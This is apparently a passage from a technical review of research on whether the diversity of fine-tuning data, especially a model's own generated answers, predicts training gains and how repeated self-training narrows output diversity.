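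This matches the pattern in the programming results, but here there is no planning step to explain it. However, Ju and colleagues chose the 100 problems for their unusually varied solutions, so the two sets differ in their problems as well. For 58% of the candidate problems, by contrast, at least ten solutions all followed essentially the same strategy.

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) used less data, did not select solutions for difference, and found almost no effect. Training on ten problems with five correct solutions each worked about as well as training on 50 problems with one solution each. The five solutions to each problem may have differed little in strategy.

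Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the cleanest design, in *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving*. They had strong models such as GPT-4o write at least ten correct solutions to each question, then built one training set from the most different solutions to each question and another from the most similar. Both sets have the same questions and only correct answers. They report that using solution divergence to choose training data improves success rates, which is the best support here for the causal claim. However, they picked whichever measure of difference worked best for each task, either edit distance or embedding similarity, which can make an effect look stronger than it is. The solutions also came from stronger models, so the result may not hold for a model's own answers, which may differ mostly in wording.

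Varied answers may also need the right training setup. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Diverse Responses with Prefix-Conditioned Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue that pairing one prompt with several responses makes the updates interfere with each other and can lead to diversity collapse. The loss is lowest when the model reproduces the mix of answers in the data, so any interference must come from how a real network, with limited training, moves towards that mix.

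One remedy is to put a different prefix before each response to the same prompt, without changing the meaning. Across several reasoning models, this raised performance by 5.3 points and measured diversity by 198.3% on average. Adding the prefixes only at inference, without further training, also improved both. Varying the prompt alone may therefore provide some of the benefit that seems to come from varied training data.

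## Does diversity measured before training predict the gain?

A diversity score measured before training may not predict how much a model will improve, even if training on varied answers does help. A reliable prediction would be useful because scoring a dataset usually takes far less compute than training on it.

People might want to predict the gain for three decisions: which data set to train a model on, which of several models would gain most from the same recipe, and which checkpoint of a model (a version saved during training) to train further. A diversity score can work for one decision and fail for another, because the candidates also differ in other ways. The evidence is strongest for choosing between data sets, but nearly all the data in those studies was written by larger models than the one being trained.

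Most of the correlations below are Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. The value is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated.

### Counting directions of learning

The best forecasts so far come from G-Vendi, which Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Prismatic Synthesis*. It is a Vendi score computed from gradients instead of embeddings. The idea starts from what one small training step on an example z does to the loss on a test example z′:

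$$\ell(z';\theta)-\ell(z';\theta')\approx\eta\,\nabla\ell(z;\theta)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta)$$

Here θ′ is the parameters after the step, and η is the step size. Training on z lowers the loss on z′ if the two gradients point the same way, and has almost no effect if they are at right angles. When the test problems are unknown, it makes sense to choose training data whose gradients point in many directions.

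To compute the score, Jung and colleagues run each example through a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, without training it. They take the gradient of the loss on the response and scale it to length 1. This vector has about half a billion entries, so they compress it to 1,024 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between vectors. The Vendi formula then gives an effective number of different gradients. For three examples with gradients (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the eigenvalues are 2/3 and 1/3, and the score is 1.89. The score can't exceed 1,024, however large the data set, because vectors with 1,024 entries produce at most 1,024 nonzero eigenvalues.

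To test the measure, they used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to generate 1.5 million mathematics problems with solutions and another 1.5 million examples of natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. They drew 300 subsets of fixed sizes between 10,000 and 100,000 examples and trained a model on each, using Llama-3.2-1B for mathematics and DeBERTa-v3-large for inference. Because random subsets all have about the same diversity, they balanced some subsets across clusters to make them more varied and built others from near neighbours to make them less varied. For each task, they measured accuracy on seven benchmarks unlike the examples used to prompt the generator.

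| Diversity measure | Correlation with accuracy, mathematics | Correlation with accuracy, language inference |
|---|---|---|
| G-Vendi | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Entropy of the reasoning skills involved | 0.81 | – |
| Vendi score from embeddings | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Mean cosine distance of embeddings | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Entropy of word pairs | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Average perplexity | −0.63 | 0.60 |

Every measure except perplexity predicted accuracy fairly well, though the researchers computed the entropy of reasoning skills only for mathematics. Perplexity's correlation with accuracy changed sign between the tasks, so nobody could use it to predict accuracy without already knowing the sign. Training on a diverse subset of 10,000 examples often gave higher accuracy than training on a less diverse one of 100,000. On the test sets of MATH and GSM8K, which supplied the examples for the generator, the correlation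 for G-Vendi fell to 0.78 and the size of the subset mattered more.

In a second experiment, Jung and colleagues generated one set of mathematics problems from 10,000 example problems and 100 invented personas, and another from 100 example problems and 10,000 personas. Training on 10,000 examples from each gave a relative accuracy of 54.8 for the first set and 38.2 for the second. G-Vendi correctly gave the first set the higher score (63.2 against 51.9), but the Vendi score from embeddings was higher for the second (22.0 against 24.5). The additional personas mostly changed the topics and phrasing, much as the invented people in the BARE comparison had changed the stories around the problems.

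The correlation depended somewhat on which small model supplied the gradients. It was 0.91 with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct but only 0.77 with the base version of Qwen2.5-0.5B. The ranking of data sets also held for other students. In three different models trained on the same five subsets, more varied subsets gave better results each time.

The researchers set the diversity of each subset themselves, so their study is closer to a causal experiment than most correlations are. But the sampling methods also changed which problems each subset contained. They produced a much wider range of diversity than random sampling would, which makes a high correlation easier to get. Jung and colleagues warn that the correlation appears only when data quality is carefully controlled, so G-Vendi can't rank two data sets from unrelated sources.

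This evidence has two further limitations for self-training. The 1-billion-parameter model trained on data written by a 72-billion-parameter model, not on its own output. Each problem also came with its own solution, so the score doesn't separate variety between prompts from variety among answers to the same prompt.

### Varied instructions or varied responses?

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, varied the diversity of instructions and responses separately. To keep quality even, they had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write a new response to each of 117,000 instructions. They then built training sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 pairs, usually at seven levels of diversity. They controlled diversity by the number of topics, the number of descriptive tags, or the number of different tokens that occur 10 to 500 times in the data. They trained hundreds of models, mostly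 from Llama-2-7B.

The score came from a judge that compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random pairs, with 50 meaning a tie. The table gives the fitted change in score between the lowest and highest diversity that each method could reach:

| Size of training set | Instructions: topics | Instructions: tags | Instructions: tokens | Responses: topics | Responses: tags | Responses: tokens |
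|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +2.4 | +4.9 | −5.5 | +0.7 | +3.6 | +5.4 |
| 20,000 | +1.7 | +3.8 | −2.8 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +6.7 |
| 30,000 | +1.5 | +2.1 | −1.8 | +0.6 | +2.0 | +10.1 |

At every size, token variety in the responses had the largest positive effect, while token variety in the instructions had a negative effect. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to SFT computing its loss only on the response.

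Of the ready-made scores the researchers checked across the sets of 10,000 pairs, response length had the highest Pearson correlation with performance (0.73), followed by the entropy of the response tokens (0.58). Token variety had much the same effect when the researchers held responses to about 500 tokens. Without that control, length could explain the effect, since longer responses contain more kinds of token and judges often prefer them.

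For instructions, self-BLEU had the highest correlation, at 0.42. Li and colleagues take this as support for varied instructions. However, self-BLEU is high when texts repeat each other, so unless they reversed its sign, the correlation is evidence for less varied instructions.

In another control, counting words instead of tokens removed the clear positive relationship. Words and tokens carry much the same content, so an effect that depends on which is counted may not come from variety of meaning. The same model wrote the training responses and judged the answers, although its verdicts differed from GPT-4 Turbo's only 8% of the time.

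None of this measures within-prompt variance, because each instruction had only one response. A set whose responses contain more distinct tokens may simply cover more subjects.

### Seven levels of diversity

In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether more diversity is always better. They had GPT-4o write training data at seven levels of diversity for two tasks: answering questions about long documents and finishing short stories. They lowered the diversity of the question data by replacing some questions with paraphrases of others. For the stories, they varied the number of seed topics from 20 to 10,000. Each set had about 30,000 examples, and they trained three models on each set, ranging from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama 3.1 (8 billion). They measured diversity by distinct-5 and performance by the loss on human-written test data.

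On both tasks, the loss fell as diversity rose. But models trained on human-written data always did better, even in the story task, where the generated data was more varied than the human data. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to distribution shift, meaning that the generated text differed from the test text. The KL divergence from human data was between 2.5 and 3.0 for the stories and at most about 0.01 for the questions, where 0 means the distributions are identical.

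Distribution shift doesn't explain the ranking of the generated sets, though it may well explain the gap between generated and human data. The most varied stories were the furthest from the human ones (3.02, compared with 2.45 for the least varied), yet the loss fell as diversity rose.

The relationship was less regular in other settings. When Zhu and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment with different amounts of data, the smallest model got worse as diversity rose, while the 1-billion-parameter model first improved and then got worse. They also added generated questions to a set of about 2,200 human-written ones. This helped up to a point, and less varied additions often worked better, especially for the 1-billion-parameter model. They conclude that moderately diverse data helps when human data is scarce and the distributions match, but highly diverse data can hurt.

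That is a reasonable summary, but it is based on distinct-5, which measures wording, and on held-out loss. Loss can fall without a gain in task success, as it did on CodeContests. Zhu and colleagues report no correlation coefficients, so their results can't be compared directly with those for G-Vendi.

### Different generators

Each study so far used a single model to generate all its data. *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) compared six generators on a benchmark called AgoraBench. Each generator produced 10,000 examples in each of nine settings, which combined three subjects with three ways of making data. The student model was always the base Llama-3.1-8B. Each generator's score was the share of the gap between this base model and Meta's official instruction-tuned version that training on its data closed, so 0% means no gain and 100%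 means a match.

Kim and colleagues then looked for properties of the data that predicted the gain. They measured the diversity of the instructions and of the responses by average cosine similarity, and also measured response quality, difficulty, perplexity and the generator's problem-solving ability. They combined these measurements into five principal components, weighted sums that capture most of the variation among them. A regression on the five components explained about a third of the variance in the gains (R² = 0.325). With 54 results, five random predictors would explain about 9% on average.

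The paper also says that the five components explain 93.4% of the variance in the results. But a principal component analysis computes that figure from the measurements alone, so it doesn't indicate how well they predict the gains. Diversity didn't stand out among the measurements, whose contributions to the components ranged from 9% to 12%. Instruction diversity contributed 11% and response diversity 9%.

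The generator closest to the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model. Its data recovered 15.9% of the improvement on average, compared with 14.1% for the 70-billion-parameter version and 11.3% for the 405-billion-parameter one. GPT-4o did best overall, at 29.5%. When the task was to write new programming problems, the figures for the three Llama models were 55.7%, 58.7% and 12.6%, from smallest to largest. So a much stronger model from the same family did not produce better training data, perhaps partly because data from a closely related model suits the student.

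### Data that suits one model and not another

Alemohammad and colleagues tested this idea with entirely self-generated data. They gave each base model only the start-of-text marker and let it write up to 1,024 tokens. Because every text had the same empty prompt, all the variance was within-prompt. They sampled at temperatures of 0.75, 1 and 1.25 without truncation, then trained for 40 passes on about 5 million tokens. They repeated each run on three separate subsets.

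Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on reasoning, mathematics and code after training on text it had generated. An equal amount of ordinary web and book text did not produce these gains, so extra training alone doesn't explain them. LLaMA-3.2-1B, trained the same way, showed no gain in mathematics, got substantially worse at code, and improved only modestly on multiple-choice tests of comprehension and knowledge. On those tests, ordinary text often worked as well as the model's own.

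They then kept Qwen2.5-0.5B as the student and changed the source of the text. The student's own text worked best, followed by text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Text from Qwen3-8B, a stronger model with a different training recipe, helped less, and text from LLaMA-3.2-1B was the worst and often did harm. Qwen's text gave LLaMA no advantage over LLaMA's own text and did worse on two benchmarks, so it was not better in general.

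Neither similarity to the test questions nor the text's probability under the student model explained this ranking. Alemohammad and colleagues split Qwen's text into halves that were more and less similar to GSM8K problems, and both produced almost the same gains on GSM8K. At a temperature of 1.25, the student's average loss per token was 9.10 on its own text and 9.01 on LLaMA's, yet training on its own text improved its reasoning, while training on LLaMA's left it no better or made it worse.

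A loss of 9.1 is very high. If it is in natural logarithms, it corresponds to choosing among about 9,000 equally likely tokens at each step, so much of this text was probably close to nonsense. Such text would get a high diversity score, as random noise does.

Temperature changed the results only when the source suited the student. When Qwen trained on its own text, a temperature of 1.25 gave the largest early gain on GSM8K, but that gain faded, while lower temperatures gave smaller, steadier gains. Changing the temperature did not make LLaMA's text a good source for Qwen. The study did not compute a diversity score, so such a score might still have predicted the gain within a single pair of source and student. But the study shows that a high temperature does not guarantee a gain, even when all the variety is within-prompt.

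The gains don't seem to come from rehearsing memorized text. In separate runs with Pythia-6.9B, the researchers could extract about 540 passages of the original training data word for word before self-training and 34 afterward. Over the same run, accuracy rose by about 2.5 points on ARC-Challenge and 1.5 on HellaSwag.

Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that text from a compatible source moves the parameters in directions useful to the student, although they did not measure those directions. If they are right, this also limits G-Vendi, which measures how many directions the gradients cover but not whether those directions help the student.

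Only scattered comparisons address whether diversity predicts which model will gain more from training. In the early RFT work, LLaMA-33B wrote fewer distinct solutions than LLaMA-7B and gained nothing, as a diversity score would predict, but the models differed in many other ways. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) compared base models trained to have different levels of token entropy. Higher entropy did not lead to higher pass@k, and the models trained to favour precision did better in mathematics and code. However, the study compared the models' performance without measuring how much further training improved them. A proper test would need dozens of models trained with the same recipe.

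### Which checkpoint to train further

Developers often run SFT first and reinforcement learning second, so they want to know which SFT checkpoint will end up best. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models to find out, using over a million GPU hours. They kept the starting model and the reinforcement learning recipe fixed, and changed either the number of examples and passes during SFT or the choice of examples. Other models had written the SFT data. These are the correlations between each predictor, measured after SFT, and the average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks after reinforcement learning:

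| What changed during SFT | Model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The dashes are there because the loss isn't comparable between data sets with different distributions. Accuracy after SFT was misleading on its own, because repeating the same examples many times, or choosing only short ones, raised it but left less room for reinforcement learning to improve the model.

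Pass@64 probably predicts the gain because it measures how many problems the model can solve at least occasionally. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves half of them 95% of the time and the rest 5% of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 0.5, but pass@64 is 0.5 for the first and 0.98 for the second. Reinforcement learning needs rewards that vary between attempts at the same problem, and only the second model gets them.

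These correlations are with final accuracy, not with the gain, and a checkpoint that starts higher will often finish higher. They also exclude Qwen3-4B, whose checkpoints all finished at about the same level regardless of their SFT. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found a similar pattern in checkpoints from earlier in training, where a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning went with a higher pass@k afterwards, but it also compared levels rather than gains.

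Pass@64 is not a diversity score either, because it depends only on the chance of success on each problem. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on school mathematics with either GRPO or a form of RFT that kept the shortest correct answer. The two methods moved three measures of diversity in opposite directions, with no overlap between the three runs of each. Yet neither method was consistently better on pass@8 or pass@32.

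Predicting which individual problems a model will learn to solve is harder still. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) compared the gains on each problem across independent reinforcement learning runs from two base models. The best signal from the base model had a correlation of 0.36 with the gains for one base model and 0.17 for the other. The gains of an existing checkpoint, trained from the same base model by a different group of methods, predicted these gains better, with median correlations of 0.50 and 0.33. The study therefore recommends testing such a checkpoint, where one exists, and ranking problems by how much it improved on each.

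### Entropy and reward

Token entropy is the easiest diversity measure to record during training, and an early result suggested that it sets a limit on what reinforcement learning can achieve. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) trained 11 models from four families with three algorithms. Within the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gain. A simple formula fitted the relationship between performance R and entropy H:

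$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

When entropy reaches zero, performance is b − a and can rise no further. If the entropy is H₀ at the start, the total gain available is

$$\Delta R=a\,(e^{H_0}-1)$$

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.7 (invented values), a model that starts at an entropy of 0.6 has a performance of 0.34 and can reach at most 0.50. The starting entropy alone doesn't give a forecast of the gain, because a and b come from fitting the curve to a training run. A model with more entropy at the start therefore won't necessarily gain more, although the formula seems to imply that it will. The formula describes how entropy and performance move together during a run in which nobody intervenes to keep entropy up.

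Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) later intervened on entropy directly in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems with GRPO, and in one run they added a term to the objective that kept entropy near its original level. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising in that run and ended higher than in the run without that term, so a model can improve without a large drop in entropy.

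They also measured the correlation between entropy and performance in their trained models:

| Benchmark | Average accuracy | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
| Minerva | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Average accuracy has no consistent relationship with entropy. Models with less entropy were clearly better at programming but worse at following instructions, even though all had trained only on mathematics. The relationship with pass@64, in the right-hand column, is more consistent. Models with more entropy scored higher on all five mathematics benchmarks. Jin and colleagues also found that entropy closely tracked the diversity of responses, so these results are also evidence about diversity.

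Comparisons between training methods also show that higher entropy doesn't predict a better model. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), one method drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still reached 71.0% on MATH500 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 77.2% for the best method. The ranking of methods changed with model size and benchmark and did not follow entropy. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) found that two methods designed to promote diversity raised entropy substantially without a matching improvement in reasoning. Entropy is still useful for noticing that a model has stopped exploring.

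### Testing V_w and V_b separately

No published study appears to split the embedding variance of self-generated data into V_w and V_b and compare each part with the gain from fine-tuning. Of the closest studies, *p1* split reward variance and related the parts to improvement, but it optimized system prompts and left the model unchanged. Haase and colleagues split the variance of creative answers but didn't train a model. *Escaping the Mode Lottery* reported variance ratios, but these concerned loss and covered only four data sets. Gurung and colleagues ran planning experiments but didn't measure diversity before training.

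Such a test has to deal with a mathematical constraint. For embeddings of length 1,

$$V_w+V_b=1-\|\mu\|^2$$

where μ is the average of all the responses. When the prompts are unrelated, the total hardly changes, because answers to different questions are unlike each other whatever the model does. With the earlier rough figures of 0.20 for V_w and 0.69 for V_b, raising V_w to 0.30 would lower V_b to 0.59. Any positive correlation between V_w and the gain would then appear as a negative correlation for V_b, and no analysis could tell the two effects apart.

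The prompts therefore have to vary in breadth as well. Researchers could take one model and build about 30 training sets from its own correct answers. Some would use prompts from a single narrow topic and others from many topics. Within each collection of prompts, they could sample 32 answers per prompt and keep either four similar ones or four different ones. The number of prompts, the number of answers and their average length would be the same in every set. After fine-tuning on each, they would fit

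$$\text{gain}=\alpha+\beta_w V_w+\beta_b V_b+\text{error}$$

and check how well the fitted equation predicts the gains for training sets left out of the fit. They would also need to compare it with simpler predictors, such as the model's success rate on the prompts and its pass@k.

With few training sets, large correlations can arise by chance. A correlation has to exceed 0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level with 10 sets, and 0.36 with 30. Noise in the gains also weakens real correlations. If the true gains have a standard deviation of 1 point and each training run adds random noise of the same size, a perfect predictor of the true gains would have a correlation of only 0.71 with the measured gains. Averaging four runs per set would raise this to 0.89.

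Comparing models requires a different version of the test, in which 20 or 30 models answer the same prompts and then each trains on its own answers. The analysis would have to account for starting accuracy, since a model that already solves nearly every problem has little left to gain.

Both versions could use gradients as well as embeddings, because the law of total variance applies to any vectors. Jung and colleagues' results suggest that gradients would predict the gain better, at least when answers to the same prompt differ in method and not just wording.

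## What does self-training do to the diversity of the next round's data?

When self-training runs for several rounds, each trained model generates the data for the next round. Variety lost in one round is missing from all later data unless something restores it. A data set can therefore be diverse enough to improve a model once but leave its outputs too uniform for another round.

### How a rare approach disappears

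Suppose a model solves a problem by method A 90% of the time and by method B 10% of the time. We draw ten solutions and train a new model that reproduces the proportions in the sample exactly. The chance that none of the ten uses B is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If that happens, the new model never uses B, and no later sample can contain it.

B's expected share stays at 10%, because some samples contain too many Bs and others too few. The expected variety still falls. If p is the share of B, two independent solutions use different methods with probability 2p(1−p). The share p′ in a sample of n solutions has variance p(1−p)/n, and so

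$$\mathbb{E}\big[2p'(1-p')\big]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\,2p(1-p)$$

With ten samples, each round removes a tenth of the expected variety, which goes from 0.18 to about 0.06 after ten rounds.

Larger samples slow this down. With 1,000 solutions, B is almost certain to survive. But a method that the model uses once in 1,000 attempts still has a 37% chance of being absent from the sample, so the rarest methods tend to disappear first. A real network also shares what it learns across prompts, so a method missing from the sample for one problem may survive because it appears in the samples for others.

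Diversity falls much faster if we keep only the solutions that reach the most common answer. Suppose methods A and B give different answers. B disappears whenever it occurs fewer than five times in the ten solutions, which happens 99.8% of the time, even if B is correct and A is wrong.

A low sampling temperature has a similar effect. If the choice between the methods depends on a single token, sampling at a temperature of 0.75 changes the odds from 9 to 1 to 9^(1/0.75), or about 19 to 1. If the model fits its training data exactly in each round, four such rounds bring the odds to about 1,000 to 1.

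### Accuracy rises while variety falls

Wu, Li and Liu (2025), in *Progress or Regress?*, found this kind of narrowing in repeated self-training. They first fine-tuned three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions with reference answers. In each later round, the current model generated 50 answers per question at a temperature of 0.75. The researchers then trained it by SFT on the correct answers, by direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, or by alternating between the two methods. DPO makes the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one.

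With SFT, Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 61.8% to a peak of 68.9%. Over the five rounds, its answers became less varied in wording (distinct-n), meaning (cosine distance) and the equations they used, with all three training methods. Variety fell among correct answers as well as incorrect ones, so the removal of errors can't explain all of the decline. Wu and colleagues call this rise in accuracy alongside declining abilities elsewhere "self-improvement reversal".

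They also looked at the problems that a later model solved with its most probable answer but the first model did not. Given up to 64 attempts, the first model solved nearly all of these as well. Much of the improvement therefore came from making answers more probable that the model could already find. (On a multiple-choice benchmark, 64 attempts would find most of the right answers by guessing, but the pattern also appeared in mathematics and programming.)

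After training on GSM8K, the two methods that included SFT did worse on algebra problems from another benchmark. Wu and colleagues suggest that the loss of variety may be the cause, but they did not run a version that preserved variety. They also did not separate the effect of the filter from that of the low temperature, which narrows the data by itself.

### Losses at different stages of training

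How much diversity a model loses also depends on where its training data comes from. Karouzos and colleagues followed Olmo 3 through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and measured the mean cosine distance between 16 answers to each prompt. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
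|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Other models wrote the SFT data, so the first two rows don't measure self-training. The reasoning examples for Think came from only two models. The Instruct version started from Think's SFT checkpoint and trained on data from more sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. New data can therefore undo some of the narrowing. Turning off Think's written reasoning at test time did not restore diversity.

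In *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) attribute narrowing under SFT to the model neglecting rare patterns in the new data and forgetting some of what it learned before.

RL-Zero comes closest to self-training because it skips the first two stages and learns from rewards on the model's own attempts. It lost the least diversity, but it also changed the least. The RL-Zero models scored between 50% and 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

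The lost variety made further sampling less useful. One RL-Zero model and the Think model with its reasoning turned off both scored about 49% on algebra problems. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse, and a majority vote over 16 answers raised its accuracy by 15 points, compared with 7 points for the Think model.

### Learning from a sampled demonstration

Some methods of self-distillation favour common answers even when every answer is correct. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied a method similar to the on-policy self-training of Sick and colleagues. The student again learns to match a teacher that has seen a solution, but here that solution is a demonstration, meaning a correct answer sampled from the student. These are the average results on science questions in four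 subjects:

| Model | Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 71.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 72.7% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 73.4% | 78.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation, one demonstration | 69.1% | 75.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Self-distillation, three demonstrations | 68.7% | 75.3% |

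Self-distillation did better with a single attempt and worse with 16. The explanation comes from comparing what each method would produce if it reached its optimum. Let π₀ be the original model's distribution, r the reward and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from π₀. For reinforcement learning, the optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Two correct answers earn the same reward, so the ratio of their probabilities doesn't change. For self-distillation with a demonstration d, the optimum is

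$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_d\Big[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid d)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big]\Big)$$

The exponent measures how much the demonstrations raise the probability of y on average. Suppose methods A and B again have shares of 90% and 10%, and seeing a demonstration multiplies the odds of its method by 4. Nine in ten demonstrations use A, so with β = 0 the odds of A grow by a factor of 4^(0.9−0.1), or about 3, from 9:1 to about 27:1. B's share falls from 10% to 3.5%, whereas the reinforcement learning optimum leaves it at 10%.

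In this example, showing A and B equally often would leave the odds unchanged. But when Nicolicioiu and colleagues used more varied demonstrations from other models in a path-finding task, the students' answers remained uniform, so biased demonstrations can't be the only cause. The training loss also tends to concentrate a model on a few of its good answers.

On the science questions, token entropy was higher after self-distillation than after GRPO even though pass@16 was lower, so token entropy didn't reveal the problem. Not all self-distillation has this trade-off, since one round of simple self-distillation raised both pass@1 and pass@5.

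### Fewer words, used more evenly

Whether diversity falls can depend on the measure. Srivastava fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own text for nine rounds, sampling at temperature 1 without truncation or quality filtering. In 13,000 words of output, the final model used 24% fewer distinct words than the original, but its collision entropy was 0.91 bits higher.

The number of different words is called richness. Collision entropy is based on the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same:

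$$H_2=-\log_2\sum_i p_i^2$$

where p_i is the share of the text that word i takes up. Squaring gives common words most of the influence. Suppose one word makes up half of a text and ten others make up 5% each. The sum of squares is 0.25 + 10 × 0.0025 = 0.275, so the collision entropy is 1.86 bits. A text with eight equally common words has a sum of 0.125 and a collision entropy of 3 bits. It has three fewer words than the first text, but it uses them more evenly.

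GPT-2 changed in the same way. It lost rare words, and "the" fell from 4.9% of the text to 1.8%. The ten most common words, all function words like "the", accounted for the entire rise in collision entropy. Samples of up to 1,000 words contained more distinct words than before, because the lost rare words only appear in longer texts.

Small changes in sampling reversed the direction of both measures. The next table uses longer texts of 48,000 to 70,000 words, in which the loss of rare words is more visible. The last column shows how many times higher the model's perplexity on human text became, where higher is worse:

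| Sampling of the training data | Different words | Collision entropy (bits) | Perplexity on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.7 | −95% | −1.50 | × 11.6 |
| T = 0.9 | −87% | −0.89 | × 7.8 |
| T = 1 | −43% | +0.94 | × 3.8 |
| T = 1.1 | +85% | +4.87 | × 8.1 |
| T = 1.5 | +248% | +7.25 | × 109.8 |
| T = 1, top-p 0.8 | −95% | −1.22 | × 22.4 |

Below temperature 1, the text became repetitive. Above it, the model used more and more different words but got much worse at predicting human text, so a rise in diversity doesn't show that self-training is working well. A mixed change in diversity doesn't show damage either. When Srivastava fine-tuned GPT-2 on human text, the model also used fewer different words and relied less on the most common one, but its perplexity on other human text improved.

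These measures pool the words from all prompts, so they don't show whether answers to the same prompt became more alike. GPT-2 is also far smaller than current models. The experiment had no filter for correctness, so it is better evidence about repeated copying than about RFT.

### When the random numbers repeat

Some of the fastest collapses in diversity may come from the sampling software. A number called the seed determines the random numbers a program uses to sample text. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that when researchers give the program vLLM one seed for a whole batch of prompts, every prompt gets the same random draws. Reusing the seed in the next round repeats those draws.

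At each step, vLLM draws a random number for every possible token, divides the token's probability by that number, and picks the token with the highest result. For a single prompt this is ordinary sampling. Across a batch, though, a token with a very small draw x wins in many unrelated texts at once. Averaged over the other tokens' draws, its chance of winning is

$$w_x(p)=e^{-x(1-p)/p}$$

With p = 0.1 and x = 0.05, the token appears in 64% of the texts instead of the expected 10%. Training on those texts makes the token more probable. If its probability rises to 0.2 and the same draw occurs again, it appears in 82% of the texts.

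Liu and Han separated the two parts of the problem in a three-round experiment. In each round they trained a fresh copy of the base model on 2,100 texts from the previous round's model. The last two columns show the share of four-word sequences that were unique at the end, starting from 0.98 or higher:

| Same draws for every prompt | Same draws in every round | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
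| Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The rapid collapse occurred in seven models from five families, and giving each prompt its own seed prevented it in all of them. It did not occur at a temperature of 0.7.

After this fix, five of the eight models tested still drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three rounds, although nearly all their four-word sequences were unique. When Liu and Han sampled from the collapsed StableLM-2-1.6B with a separate seed for each prompt, 46% of the outputs still contained the phrase that had previously filled all of its texts.

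At least one published study of model collapse reused seeds in this way. In one round of its released data, three quarters of the texts occurred 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han did not check how many other reports of rapid collapse have the same flaw. Seed reuse doesn't explain the GPT-2 results, because Srivastava used new random numbers in every round.

### Rewarding unusual reasoning

One remedy is to reward variety during training. Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, started from a method called TTRL, in which a model treats the majority vote among its own answers as correct and learns by reinforcement learning to agree with it. Their alternative, EVOL-RL, keeps the majority vote but gives a higher reward to reasoning that differs from the rest. The novelty of a response is

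$$u=1-\tfrac12\big(\bar s+m\big)$$

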